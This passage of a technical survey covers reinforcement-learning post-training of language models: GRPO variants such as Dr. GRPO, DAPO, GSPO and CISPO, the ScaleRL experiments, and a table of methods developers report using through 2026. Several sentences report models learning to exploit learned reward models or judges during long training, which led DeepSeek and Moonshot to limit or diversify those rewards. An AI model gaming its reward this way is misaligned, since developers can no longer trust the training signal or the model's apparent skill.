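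Liu and colleagues' fix, Dr. GRPO ("GRPO Done Right"), removes both divisions. Its advantage is the reward minus the group's mean, which is the same as RLOO's apart from a constant factor. It divides the loss by a constant, which is 1,000 tokens in the table.

When a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model was trained with each method, GRPO's answers kept getting longer after the reward had almost stopped rising, while Dr. GRPO's did not. Dr. GRPO's wrong answers on tests were also much shorter. Accuracy was about the same, so the benefit was that Dr. GRPO used less computation. The answers of DeepSeek's R1-Zero model also grew longer throughout training. Many people took this as a sign that the model was learning to reason, but the Qwen result suggests that some of the growth may have come from the loss.

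The mistake behind the length bias predates GRPO, so removing the critic did not cause it. Liu and colleagues found the same division by length in the PPO code of five open-source projects. They suspect that programmers carried it over from pretraining, where every sequence has the same length and the division is harmless. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) lists seven other methods that leave out the division.

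The case against dividing by the standard deviation is weaker. The division gives extra weight to questions that the model almost always gets right or almost always gets wrong, as the earlier comparison with REINFORCE showed. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) argues that this extra weight follows from the objective that GRPO approximately maximizes, $2\arcsin\sqrt p$.

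Dividing by the group's standard deviation gives extra weight to very easy and very hard questions, but it doesn't make them dominate training. If the model's only parameter is the log-odds of a correct answer, a question it solves 10% of the time produces an update 60% as large as that from a question it solves half the time. With Dr. GRPO, which omits the division, the figure is 36%. The division made almost no difference in Xiong and colleagues' experiments, but it can matter more when rewards are continuous. Wei and colleagues left it out of their main control experiments because groups' standard deviations there can differ by orders of magnitude.

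### Lost variety and wasted groups

In the ByteDance team's first GRPO runs, the policy's entropy fell quickly and some groups contained nearly identical answers. The researchers blamed the upper clipping limit. With the usual limit of 1.2 times the old probability, a token at 90% can rise to 100%, but a token at 1% can rise only to 1.2% before clipping removes its gradient. DAPO raises the upper limit to 1.28. A token that starts at 1% and reaches the limit in ten consecutive batches rises to 6% under the old limit and 12% under the new one. The lower limit stays at 0.8, because loosening it could push the probabilities of unlikely tokens to zero.

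DAPO's dynamic sampling discards groups in which every answer earns the same reward and samples answers to more prompts until the batch is full. The model learns nothing from such groups, and they become more common as it learns to solve its training problems. DAPO also weights every token in a group equally by dividing the summed loss by the group's total number of tokens.

Two further changes concern answers that reach the length limit, which GRPO had treated as wrong even if the reasoning up to that point was sound. The researchers first ignored these answers in the loss, then added a penalty that grows as an answer lengthens from 16,384 to 20,480 tokens. In the table, each row adds one change to the row above.

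| Training method | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|
| GRPO | 30% |
| Ignore answers that were cut off | 36% |
| Raise the upper clipping limit | 38% |
| Penalize length gradually | 41% |
| Weight every token equally | 42% |
| Use dynamic sampling (full DAPO) | 50% |

The two changes to the loss formula, clipping and token weights, added only 3 of the 20 points. The other 17 came from choosing which answers to train on and how to score them. The order in which the changes were added may have affected these figures, and a single AIME problem is worth 3.3 points, so the smaller gains are uncertain. Dynamic sampling generates more text per update. The researchers say this doesn't have to slow training much, since a few very long answers usually determine how long each round takes.

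### One ratio for the whole response

Mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through a few of many small subnetworks, cause a different problem. *Group Sequence Policy Optimization* (Zheng, Liu and colleagues, 2025) studied a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. After one gradient update, about 10% of the subnetworks chosen for the same response had changed. A token's probability can then jump even if the update had little to do with that token, which makes PPO's ratio unreliable. GRPO worked on this model only when the program recorded the subnetworks used during sampling and reused them to compute the ratios, which took extra memory and communication.

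Their method, GSPO, replaces the token ratios with their geometric mean over the response:

$$s_i=\left(\frac{\pi_\theta(y_i\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{old}}(y_i\mid x)}\right)^{1/|y_i|}.$$

Jumps in opposite directions largely cancel, so $s_i$ stays close to 1 and the clipping limits can be very narrow. The researchers set them at 0.9997 and 1.0004. Suppose one token in a correct 1,000-token answer becomes three times as likely and the others do not change. GRPO clips that token and trains on the other 999. GSPO's ratio is $3^{1/1000}\approx1.0011$, which is above the upper limit, so GSPO does not train on any of the answer. GSPO clipped about a hundred times as many tokens as GRPO, yet it reached higher scores with the same compute and did not need the recorded subnetworks.

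The reason GSPO works is less clear. *Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm* (2025) compares training a Qwen3 model of the same size with and without the ratio as a weight, keeping the clipping in both cases. The learning curves were nearly the same, which suggests that clipping accounts for most of GSPO's benefit.

GSPO has not always been stable either. In *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025), several GSPO runs collapsed partway through training. Restarting from an earlier checkpoint rescued the runs with an 8-billion-parameter model but not those with Llama 4 Scout, a mixture-of-experts model of the kind GSPO was mainly meant to stabilize.

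### Clipping that silences rare words

Clipping can also exclude the most important tokens from updates. *MiniMax-M1* (2025), a report on a reasoning model from the Chinese company MiniMax, describes this happening to words such as "However", "Wait" and "Recheck". These words often start a new line of reasoning, but the base model rarely used them. After the first of 16 updates on each batch, their ratios often exceeded the clipping limit, so these words contributed nothing to the remaining updates.

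Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Part I: Tricks or Traps?*, saw a similar pattern in Qwen3 models. Clipping mostly affected connecting words such as "therefore" and "but" when the upper limit was 1.2, and common words such as "is" and "the" when it was 1.28.

MiniMax's method, CISPO, keeps every token in the gradient and limits only its weight:

$$\min(\rho_{i,t},\,c)\;A_i\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_{i,t}\mid x,y_{i,<t}).$$

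If "Wait" appears in a correct answer and its probability has risen from 1% to 3%, the ratio is 3. GRPO gives the token no weight, whereas CISPO with $c=5$ gives it a weight of 3. Without the cap, CISPO is REINFORCE with a correction for old samples, so this repair makes GRPO more like the older method. On Qwen2.5-32B, CISPO matched DAPO's AIME 2024 score in half the steps.

### When sampling and training disagree

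Some of the unreliable ratios come from software. Developers usually generate answers with one program, built for fast sampling, and compute gradients with another. The model should assign the same probabilities in both, but small arithmetic differences change them. Dropout had caused a similar problem in PPO.

For MiniMax-M1, the correlation between the two programs' probabilities was only a little above 0.9, and the reward did not rise. MiniMax's developers traced most of the error to the model's output layer. Computing that layer in 32-bit precision raised the correlation above 0.99, and training began to work. The developers had not seen the problem in smaller models with a conventional design.

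Another remedy is to treat the sampling program as a slightly different policy. Truncated importance sampling weights each token by the ratio of its training probability to its sampling probability, up to a cap. IcePop instead drops tokens whose ratio falls outside a range, which Wei and colleagues set to 0.5 to 5. If the sampling program gives a token a probability of 0.01 and the training program gives it 0.08, the ratio is 8. Truncation at 5 would give the token a weight of 5, while IcePop with that range would drop it.

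Wei and colleagues applied this correction to both PPO and GRPO, since the mismatch can affect either one. Zheng and colleagues expect GSPO to tolerate the mismatch better, because small errors matter less when averaged over a response, but they did not test this separately.

### Recipes with fewer parts

The repairs sometimes contradict each other, and the papers that proposed them tested them under different conditions. *Tricks or Traps?* tested each repair separately in the same code, training Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters, both base models and versions that had already been post-trained.

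| Change | Where it helped | Where it did not |
|---|---|---|
| Do not divide by the standard deviation | Easy problems | Hard problems, where it made little difference |
| Raise the upper clipping limit | Post-trained models | Base models, which sometimes got worse |
| Weight every token equally | Base models | Post-trained models, which usually did better with equal weight per response |
| Ignore answers that were cut off | Limit of 8,000 tokens | Limit of 20,000 tokens, where it helped much less |

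For base models, the researchers then combined PPO's clipped loss, without a critic, with only two techniques. The first weights every token equally, and the second subtracts the group's mean reward but divides by the standard deviation of the whole batch. They called the result Lite PPO, and it scored higher on average than GRPO and DAPO across six mathematics tests. On the smaller model, it kept improving while the other two peaked and then collapsed. However, the researchers had chosen the two techniques using the same models and tests, so the comparison favored Lite PPO.

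*JustRL* (2025) presents an even plainer recipe, with one training stage and fixed settings. The recipe raised one 1.5-billion-parameter model from 28% to 58% on AIME 2024 over 4,000 steps without a collapse, and the same settings worked on a second model. The two models averaged 54.9% and 64.3% on nine mathematics tests, with half the compute of more elaborate methods. Both had learned to reason before this training, and neither was large enough to test the problems that GSPO and CISPO address.

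Some of the apparent improvement from reinforcement learning on Qwen models may be recovery from an unsuitable prompt. Liu and colleagues, who introduced Dr. GRPO, found that Qwen2.5-Math-7B averaged 38.2% on five mathematics tests when given only the question, but scored 0% with the prompt format that DeepSeek had used for R1-Zero.

Many of these recipes also drop the KL penalty and the reference model it requires. Liu and colleagues argue that a program that checks answers, unlike a reward model, stays reliable however far the policy drifts. The DAPO paper adds that a model has to move far from its starting point to learn long reasoning, so the penalty would hold it back.

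Both arguments are reasonable, but neither paper reports directly testing the penalty's removal. Khatri and colleagues note that ProRL, an earlier long training run on a 1.5-billion-parameter model, kept a KL penalty as one of several stability measures. The argument about checkers also doesn't apply when a learned reward model gives the score.

### What raises the ceiling and what only saves time

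Khatri and colleagues spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours finding out which of these choices still matter in long runs. They mostly trained an 8-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems and measured its success rate on 1,000 held-out problems. To each run they fitted an S-shaped curve,

$$R(C)=R_0+\frac{A-R_0}{1+(C_{\mathrm{mid}}/C)^B},$$

where $C$ is the compute used so far, $R_0$ is the starting success rate and $A$ is the ceiling. The model has made half its total gain at $C_{\mathrm{mid}}$, and $B$ sets how steeply the curve rises.

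The experiments started with a version of GRPO that had DAPO's clipping and no KL penalty, then tested changes in runs of about 4,000 GPU-hours. Computing the output layer in 32-bit precision raised the estimated performance ceiling from 52% to 61%. Replacing DAPO's loss with CISPO or GSPO also raised it by a large margin. The three ways of scaling advantages, including Dr. GRPO's, gave similar results. Running sampling and training continuously in parallel mainly saved time.

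The researchers combined the best choices into a recipe called ScaleRL. They then reversed one choice at a time in runs of 16,000 GPU-hours, and every version reached the same ceiling to within their error margin of two percentage points. Training with DAPO's loss worked about as well as training with CISPO, but was slower. The repairs therefore seem to fix some of the same problems. The 32-bit fix greatly helped GRPO-style losses but made little difference to the 8-billion-parameter model once the rest of the recipe was in place, perhaps because CISPO is less sensitive to unreliable ratios.

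Khatri and colleagues still recommend keeping all the repairs. The 32-bit fix helped Llama 4 Scout. CISPO worked equally well with caps of 4, 5 and 8, whereas changing DAPO's upper clipping limit changed its performance ceiling.

Changes of scale had clearer effects on the ceiling than most changes to the algorithm.

| ScaleRL run | Estimated ceiling | GPU-hours to reach half the gain |
|---|---|---|
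| Standard, batches of 768 answers | 61.0% | 2,542 |
| Batches of 2,048 answers | 64.5% | 10,909 |
| Longer answers, up to about 32,000 tokens | 64.5% | 11,272 |
| Larger model, Llama 4 Scout | 71.0% | 4,242 |

By these curves, the standard run has made 97% of its total gain after 16,000 GPU-hours, while the run with larger batches has made 66%, so anyone choosing between them after a short experiment would pick the wrong one. The two batch sizes also lost entropy at nearly the same rate per step, yet the larger one did much better on other tests. Preserving entropy, the aim of DAPO's clipping change, is therefore not a reliable sign of a better model.

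The estimated ceilings depend on the choice of curve. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) compares the S-shaped curve with a simpler one that keeps rising with the logarithm of compute. Both fitted the observed results very well, because most runs end before the plateau appears. Both predicted results at up to twice the compute reliably in mathematics, but less reliably in coding and planning.

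This weakens Khatri and colleagues' comparisons based on 4,000 GPU-hours, which are too short to show directly whether a change raises the ceiling or only helps the model reach it sooner. It does not overturn their main results, because their longest run, at 100,000 GPU-hours, did level off close to the ceiling they had predicted from its first half.

### Where the complexity went

ScaleRL's loss is simpler than PPO's. It is REINFORCE with a capped weight for old samples, a group baseline and rewards scaled across the batch, without a critic or KL penalty. Much of the remaining work is in generating and selecting answers. In a typical run, 64 of the 80 GPUs generated text and 16 trained the model. The program sent new parameters to the generating GPUs partway through answers, so one answer could come from several versions of the policy. It interrupted reasoning that ran too long, discarded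 groups of answers that all received the same reward, and permanently removed problems once the model solved them in at least 90% of its attempts.

MiniMax used a strong model to test each mathematics problem and kept only those with a success rate above zero and below 90%, which left almost 50,000 out of hundreds of thousands. During training, it cut off any answer once 3,000 consecutive tokens each had a probability above 0.99, since this usually meant the model was repeating itself.

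Researchers have continued to add to GRPO. *Learning from Hard Prompts* (2026) builds on dynamic sampling by giving difficult problems larger advantages, which is nearly the opposite of Dr. GRPO's fix. *HISPO* (2026) divides responses into segments because GSPO treats a long chain of reasoning as a single unit. Some agent developers have also brought back the critic.

Removing the critic caused only part of this complexity. Because PPO has a critic, it does not need mixed groups or dynamic sampling to fill its batches. But length bias, cut-off answers and mismatched probabilities affect PPO too, and they became harder to ignore as answers grew longer and developers split sampling and training between separate programs. GRPO removed a large network and the work of training it. Developers then made most of their additions to sampling and data selection, which produced DAPO's largest gains.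 *Tricks or Traps?* and JustRL suggest that smaller models can do without many of these additions.

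## What developers report using in their released models

Most of the experiments so far compared methods on small or medium-sized models. Developers' reports show which methods they chose for the models they released. DPO replaced PPO in many chat models during 2023 and 2024, and group baselines replaced the critic in most of the reasoning models described since 2025. Developers used rejection sampling throughout, often to make data for fine-tuning.

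### Before direct preference optimization

OpenAI trained text-davinci-001 and text-davinci-002 with a method called FeedME, according to its model index, a web page for researchers. FeedME is simpler than PPO, the method described in the InstructGPT paper. OpenAI fine-tuned the models on human-written answers and on model samples that labelers rated 7 out of 7 for overall quality, which is rejection sampling with people as the filter. Before the index described FeedME, many people assumed for much of 2022 that OpenAI had used PPO for the InstructGPT models it sold. OpenAI first used PPO in this series for text-davinci-003, in November 2022. The FeedME samples came from a mix of earlier models, so reinforcement learning may still have influenced text-davinci-002 through its training data.

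OpenAI had already compared PPO with a form of rejection sampling in WebGPT (December 2021), a version of GPT-3 that searched the web and answered questions with references. Nakano, Hilton and colleagues first fine-tuned the 175-billion-parameter model on human demonstrations. After they trained it further with PPO against a reward model, people preferred its answers to the fine-tuned model's 58% of the time. The figure was 68% when they skipped PPO and instead had the fine-tuned model make 64 attempts at each question, returning the one the reward model scored highest. Combining the two methods was hardly better than rejection sampling alone.

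The researchers suggested several reasons. With 64 attempts, the model could visit many more websites and judge what it had found afterwards. They had also trained the reward model mostly on answers from fine-tuned models and best-of-n selection, so PPO may have exploited its weaknesses more easily. Best-of-n also needed no tuning, unlike PPO. But best-of-64 requires 64 attempts for every answer for as long as the model is in use, whereas rejection-sampling fine-tuning needs the extra attempts only during training.

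DeepMind and Google chose other algorithms. For Sparrow, a 70-billion-parameter dialogue model from September 2022, DeepMind used advantage actor-critic (A2C), an older method that has a critic but no clipping. Google's *RLAIF* (2023) used REINFORCE with a learned baseline, which is close to the "vanilla policy gradient" that Ahmadian and colleagues later tested. Google trained its open Gemma models (February 2024) with a variant of REINFORCE and a KL penalty. For Gemma 3, a year later, Google built on a method that trains the model to imitate the best of several samples.

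Meta trained its Llama 2 chat models (July 2023) through five versions of preference training. It used only rejection sampling for the first four, then added PPO on top of it for the fifth. Only the 70-billion-parameter model generated samples, and Meta fine-tuned the smaller models on that model's best answers. At first, each version trained only on samples from the version before it. The third version became worse at writing rhyming poems, so Meta began mixing in the best samples from all earlier versions.

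### How DPO spread

DPO appeared in May 2023, and the first widely used models trained with it came that autumn. Hugging Face released Zephyr, a 7-billion-parameter model based on Mistral 7B, in October. Its developers used about 64,000 prompts, each with four answers from various models that GPT-4 had scored. They took the highest-scoring answer as the chosen one and picked the rejected one at random from the other three. On MT-Bench, a test of conversation judged by GPT-4, Zephyr scored 7.34 out of 10, compared with 6.86 for the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model. The training took a few hours on 16 GPUs.

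The comparison with Llama 2 is somewhat biased toward DPO, because GPT-4 graded both Zephyr's training data and the test. Still, Zephyr showed that a small team could do preference training without a reward model or a sampling loop. In November the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) applied DPO to a 70-billion-parameter model, Tülu 2, using the same kind of data. This showed that DPO could work on much larger models than Rafailov and colleagues had tested.

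Larger developers modified DPO when they adopted it. For Nemotron-4 340B (June 2024), Nvidia ran DPO and then three rounds of its own variant, RPO. DPO ignores how much better the chosen answer is, so it can push down a rejected answer that was nearly as good. RPO trains the model to match the gap between the two answers' implicit rewards to the gap between their reward model scores. It therefore needs a reward model, but only to label data before training.

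Meta dropped PPO in Llama 3.1 (July 2024), whose largest version has 405 billion parameters. In each of six rounds of post-training, Meta collected new human preferences and used a reward model to pick the best answer to each prompt, typically from 10 to 30 candidates. It then fine-tuned the model on the selected answers and applied DPO. Most of the DPO pairs came from the best models of recent rounds, so the data stayed fairly close to what the current model would write.

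Meta made two changes to the DPO loss to address problems described earlier. Formatting tokens, such as the one that ends a reply, occur in both answers of a pair, so the loss pushes their probability up and down at once. Meta found that this could make the model repeat itself or stop abruptly, so it left those tokens out of the loss. It also added an ordinary next-token loss on the chosen answer, with a weight of 0.2, partly to stop the chosen answer's probability from falling.

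Apple's report on its foundation models, also from July 2024, describes a more mixed recipe. Apple collected answers from a "committee" of models trained with rejection sampling, DPO and other methods. For online training, it used RLOO's leave-one-out baseline and limited each update with a KL penalty instead of PPO's clipping. This method, MDLOO, has no critic and is one of the clearest examples of an RLOO-style baseline in a commercial product.

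### DPO beside online training

By the end of 2024, several developers were using DPO as one of several training stages. Amazon's report on its Nova models (December 2024) lists both DPO and PPO. Alibaba trained Qwen2.5 (December 2024) with DPO on about 150,000 pairs, mainly for tasks where a program or a careful check can separate good answers from bad ones. It then ran GRPO with a reward model for qualities such as helpfulness and truthfulness, starting with the prompts whose answers varied most in score, because a model trained with a group baseline learns most from them.

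Ai2 trained Tülu 3 (November 2024) with DPO and then with reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The DPO pairs included new answers from the model being trained. The reinforcement learning stage, which came last, used PPO with a critic on mathematics problems and instructions for which a program could check the answers. For the 8-billion-parameter model, this stage raised GSM8K accuracy from 84.3% to 87.6%. In February 2025, Ai2 replaced PPO with GRPO in Tülu 3.1 and reported better results, but it had also retuned the settings.

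DPO was still in Ai2's recipe a year later. For the reasoning versions of Olmo 3 (November 2025), Ai2 applied the delta learning hypothesis described earlier, pairing answers from a 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model with answers to the same prompts from a 0.6-billion-parameter one. Ai2 found that fine-tuning on the larger model's answers alone made the model worse, while DPO on the pairs improved it and gave reinforcement learning a better starting point. For reinforcement learning, Ai2 used GRPO with many of the repairs described earlier. It dropped the KL penalty and the division by the standard deviation, raised the upper clipping limit and weighted all tokens equally.

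Meta reversed the order for Llama 4 (April 2025), with light fine-tuning first, then online reinforcement learning, then light DPO. It said that too much fine-tuning or DPO beforehand could limit what the model explored during reinforcement learning. Ai2's and Meta's models and data differ too much to tell which order is better in general.

### DeepSeek's path to rule-based rewards

DeepSeek used DPO for its first general chat models, then switched to GRPO with DeepSeek-V2 in May 2024. GRPO has no critic, but V2 still used learned reward models for mathematics and code as well as for helpfulness and safety. In June 2024, DeepSeek also used a learned reward model for DeepSeek-Coder-V2, even though a program could test the code. DeepSeek argued that many problems had too few tests to catch every faulty program, and found that a reward model trained on the test results worked better than the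 raw results.

DeepSeek-R1 (January 2025) has the same architecture as DeepSeek-V3 but was trained differently, according to Raschka's *A Technical Tour of the DeepSeek Models from V3 to V3.2*. DeepSeek first trained R1-Zero by applying GRPO directly to the pretrained V3 model, with no supervised examples. The reward came from rule-based programs that checked whether the final answer matched the known one or the code passed its tests, and whether the model had put its reasoning between the required tags. DeepSeek avoided learned reward models because the model being trained tends to exploit their errors over a long run, and retraining them would have complicated the pipeline. R1-Zero's accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6% to 71.0%.

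R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes switched between languages, so the pipeline for R1 itself was longer:

1. Fine-tune the pretrained model on a few thousand examples of readable reasoning.
2. Run GRPO on problems with checkable answers, with an extra reward for staying in one language.
3. Use rejection sampling on that model to collect about 600,000 reasoning examples, add about 200,000 examples of other tasks, and fine-tune the pretrained model again on all of them.
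4. Run GRPO once more on a mix of reasoning and general prompts.

Rule-based rewards replaced the learned reward model for R1's reasoning tasks, but the last stage of training brought learned reward models back for tasks such as giving advice, because no program can check whether advice is helpful. In the version of the paper that *Nature* published in September 2025, DeepSeek reports using these preference rewards for only the last 400 of 1,700 steps, because longer training led the model to exploit them.

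DeepSeek also described two approaches that failed. One was a process reward model, which scores each step of a solution instead of only the outcome. The researchers had trouble defining a step in general reasoning and deciding whether an intermediate step was correct. Automatic labels were unreliable, and human labels were too expensive to collect at scale. The model being trained could also learn to exploit the scorer, as it can with other reward models. DeepSeek concluded that a process reward model could help rank finished answers, but its benefits in large-scale training did not justify the extra computation.

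The other failure was Monte Carlo tree search, which had helped programs master Go and chess. The model broke each answer into parts, and a value network guided a search over ways to continue. But there are exponentially more ways to continue a text than there are moves in a board game. The researchers limited how far the search could expand each branch, but the model then got stuck on mediocre solutions. The search also depended on a value network that could judge partial solutions, which they found hard to train. In the VinePPO experiments, PPO's critic also had difficulty judging partial solutions.

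DeepSeek made the smaller R1 models by fine-tuning open Qwen and Llama models on the 800,000 examples from step 3, without reinforcement learning. The 32-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 72.6% on AIME 2024 after this training, compared with 47% when the same pretrained model was trained with large-scale reinforcement learning instead. Training a small model on a stronger model's successful answers worked much better than having it learn from its own attempts.

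### Moonshot's version of the DPO formula

Moonshot, another Chinese developer, published Kimi K1.5 in the same month as R1. Like R1, it used no critic, process rewards or tree search. Moonshot's researchers had a different objection to the critic. They argued that it would penalize a wrong step in a chain of reasoning, even though the model can learn from making a mistake, noticing it and recovering.

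Their optimizer is not GRPO. horizon-llm's *OpenKimi*, an open reimplementation, describes the algorithm behind K1.5 and its successor K2 as policy mirror descent. The method starts from the formula on which DPO depends, with the policy from the start of each round, $\pi_{\mathrm{old}}$, as the reference:

$$r(x,y)-\tau\log Z(x)=\tau\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{old}}(y\mid x)}.$$

DPO gets rid of $Z(x)$ by subtracting one answer's reward from another's. Moonshot samples a group of answers and replaces $\tau\log Z(x)$ with their mean reward, $\bar r$. Training then minimizes the squared difference between the two sides:

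$$\Big(r(x,y)-\bar r-\tau\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{old}}(y\mid x)}\Big)^2.$$

If a model is right a quarter of the time and a correct answer earns 1, the mean reward is 0.25. The exact value of $\tau\log Z$ is 0.36 when $\tau=1$ and 0.26 when $\tau=10$, so the mean reward is a good approximation when the penalty on change is strong. On the first step of each round, the log-ratio is zero and the gradient points in the same direction as REINFORCE with a group-mean baseline, so two teams that began with different formulas arrived at nearly the same first step.

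Moonshot also experimented with DPO and rejection sampling to shorten K1.5's answers. For *Kimi K2* (2025), it focused more on agents and used a joint reinforcement-learning stage in real and synthetic environments.

### Critics and group baselines in 2025

ByteDance is the main exception to the move away from critics. For Seed1.5-Thinking (April 2025), it used both VAPO, which has a repaired critic, and DAPO, which has none, so it evidently considered the critic worth keeping.

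Other reports from 2025 describe group baselines. Alibaba ran GRPO on 3,995 problems for the first reinforcement-learning stage of its largest Qwen3 models (May 2025), and accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 70.1% to 85.1% in 170 steps. Alibaba later switched to GSPO, and MiniMax used CISPO for MiniMax-M1. For GLM-4.5 (August 2025), Zhipu used GRPO without a KL penalty, training separate experts and then distilling them into one model. Nvidia, which had relied on DPO and RPO in 2024, used GRPO for Nemotron 3 Nano (December 2025), with programs checking the outputs on some tasks and a language model judging them on others.

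Alibaba also found a way to train its smaller models with less compute. In on-policy distillation, the small model writes the answer and a larger model supplies a probability for each token. Starting from the same 8-billion-parameter model, reinforcement learning reached 67.6% on AIME 2024 after 17,920 GPU-hours, while on-policy distillation reached 74.4% after about 1,800. The 1,800 GPU-hours exclude the compute used to train the larger model.

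### Specialists and distillation in 2026

In 2026 DeepSeek and Moonshot made on-policy distillation the last stage for their largest models. DeepSeek's previous flagship, *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), had owed much of its performance to more computation for reinforcement learning, and its pipeline included a stage that mixed different kinds of task. According to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), distillation replaced that stage entirely. DeepSeek now fine-tunes a separate specialist for each domain, improves it with GRPO, and trains a single student on more than ten of these teachers. The loss is

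$$\mathcal{L}(\theta)=\sum_i w_i\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{E_i}\big),$$

where $\pi_{E_i}$ is a specialist and $w_i$ is its weight. This is the KL penalty from RLHF, with specialists in place of the starting model and no reward to set against it.

Many implementations reuse reinforcement-learning code for this loss, with $\log(\pi_E/\pi_\theta)$ as the advantage of each sampled token. If the student gives two possible tokens 50% each and the teacher gives them 90% and 10%, the advantage is +0.59 when the student samples the first and −1.61 when it samples the second. DeepSeek found such estimates noisy and often unstable, so it compares the two distributions over the whole vocabulary, which gives the exact divergence of 0.51 every time. Both methods give each token its own signal, which PPO's critic was supposed to provide and GRPO dropped.

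The drawback is that training requires a new set of large networks, the teachers. DeepSeek keeps their weights in shared storage and loads them when needed. The program saves each teacher's last internal state and recomputes the teacher's probabilities from it during training, because storing a probability for each of more than 100,000 vocabulary entries at every position would take too much space.

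DeepSeek also dropped the usual reward model for tasks that no program can check. The policy itself now judges answers against written criteria, and reinforcement learning trains it to both judge and answer. DeepSeek reports that this needs only a small set of human annotations. Moonshot's *Kimi K2.5 Technical Report* (2026) also describes language-model judges, used in addition to program checks for agents that write code or search the web. Moonshot used several sets of criteria to make it harder for the model to exploit any one set.

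*Kimi K3* (2026) reports that the model's reinforcement learning covered general, agentic and coding tasks at several levels of reasoning effort. *How Kimi K3 Engineered Its Way to the Frontier*, an outside account of the full technical report, describes nine separately trained models, one for each combination of three domains and three effort levels. Moonshot then distilled all nine into a single student model. The student generated its own attempts, and the reward for each token was a clipped log-ratio of the kind DeepSeek had found too noisy.

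DeepSeek's next model kept the same stages and used more than 40 teachers. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) reports no new post-training algorithm and attributes "essentially all of the observed gains" to better data and environments. For coding agents, one model builds a task from a real software project, others try to solve it, and another inspects the result for errors and loopholes. Training used millions of sandboxes at once, each an isolated environment where agents run commands.

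The optimizer remained simple. DeepSeek had the model answer at different effort levels and subtracted from each answer's reward the mean reward of answers at the same level, so it never compared a short answer with one that the model had been told to think about longer. It also penalized length, with a smaller penalty at higher requested effort, which trained the model to distinguish the levels.

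More of the difficulty was in scheduling. DeepSeek used to start a new prompt only after a whole group of attempts had finished, so one slow attempt could hold up the process. It now starts a new prompt once enough attempts have finished, whichever groups they belong to. This eases the waiting that led Hou and colleagues to bring back a critic. But short answers finish first and can dominate the early batches, so DeepSeek discards some of them. It also ignores tokens that a much older version of the policy generated.

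Some developers also still use rejection sampling. Tencent trained *Hy-Embodied-VLM-1.0* (2026), a model for robots and other physical agents, with two stages of GRPO and then rejection-sampling fine-tuning. That order resembles the middle of the R1 pipeline.

### The reports side by side

The table gives the date of each model or its report. A dash means the method was not available yet or the developer does not report using it. "Checks" means checks done by a program, and "judge" means a language model that grades answers.

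| Model | Date | Optimizer | Critic | Source of reward or preferences | Rejection sampling | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| text-davinci-002 | 2022 | Fine-tuning only | No | Human ratings | Yes | – |
| Sparrow | Sep 2022 | A2C | Yes | Reward models | When answering | – |
| text-davinci-003 | Nov 2022 | PPO | Yes | Reward model | – | – |
| Llama 2 | Jul 2023 | PPO | Yes | Reward models | Yes | – |
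| Zephyr | Oct 2023 | DPO | No | GPT-4 ratings | – | Yes |
| Tülu 2 | Nov 2023 | DPO | No | GPT-4 ratings | – | Yes |
| Gemma | Feb 2024 | REINFORCE variant | Not stated | Reward model | – | – |
| DeepSeek-V2 | May 2024 | GRPO | No | Reward models, rules | – | – |
| Nemotron-4 340B | Jun 2024 | DPO, RPO | No | Reward model | – | Yes |
| Llama 3.1 | Jul 2024 | DPO | No | Human choices, reward model | Yes | Yes |
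| Apple's models | Jul 2024 | MDLOO | No | Reward model | Yes | Yes |
| Tülu 3 | Nov 2024 | DPO, PPO | Yes | AI ratings, checks | – | Yes |
| Nova | Dec 2024 | DPO, PPO | Yes | Human preferences, reward model | – | Yes |
| Qwen2.5 | Dec 2024 | DPO, GRPO | No | Checks, reward model | Yes | Yes |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Jan 2025 | GRPO | No | Checks, later reward models | Yes | – |
| Kimi K1.5 | Jan 2025 | Mirror descent | No | Checks, reward models | Yes | To shorten answers |
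| Llama 4 | Apr 2025 | Online RL, DPO | Not stated | Not stated | – | Yes |
| Seed1.5-Thinking | Apr 2025 | VAPO, DAPO | In VAPO | Checks, reward models | – | – |
| Qwen3 | May 2025 | GRPO, later GSPO | No | Checks, reward models | Yes | – |
| MiniMax-M1 | Jun 2025 | CISPO | No | Checks, reward models | – | – |
| GLM-4.5 | Aug 2025 | GRPO | No | Checks, human and AI feedback | Yes | – |
| Olmo 3 | Nov 2025 | DPO, GRPO variant | No | Checks, judge | – | Yes |
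| Nemotron 3 Nano | Dec 2025 | GRPO | No | Checks, judge | – | – |
| DeepSeek-V4 | Jun 2026 | GRPO, distillation | No | Checks, judge | – | – |
| Kimi K3 | Jul 2026 | RL, distillation | Not stated | Task rewards, teachers | – | – |
| Hy-Embodied-VLM-1.0 | Jul 2026 | GRPO | No | Task-specific rewards | Yes | – |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | Sep 2026 | GRPO, distillation | No | Checks, teachers | – | – |

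### What adoption leaves open

The table mostly covers developers that publish their weights. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google disclose little about how they train their best models. OpenAI lets customers fine-tune its models with DPO and choose $\beta$, but that isn't evidence that it uses DPO internally. *Do LLMs Understand Sequential Structure?* (2026) gives the training stages of DeepSeek-V4-Flash, one of the models it tested, but even the parameter counts of GPT-4.1 and GPT-5-mini were secret. This is a serious gap because Moonshot itself ranks Kimi K3 behind Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, and the strongest models could rely on critics without anyone outside those companies knowing.

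Published recipes can also differ from what a company deploys, as happened with InstructGPT. Developers' choices are not independent, because many start from the same open models and training code. If ten teams use GRPO, that may be due more to one early success and a convenient implementation than to ten separate tests.

A new model usually has new data, more computation and a different architecture as well as a new optimizer. DeepSeek's coding agent improved from 54.4% to 74.2% on the DeepSWE benchmark between V4-Flash and V4.1-Flash, while the optimization method stayed essentially the same. If DeepSeek had also introduced a new loss, outsiders might have attributed the improvement to that loss.

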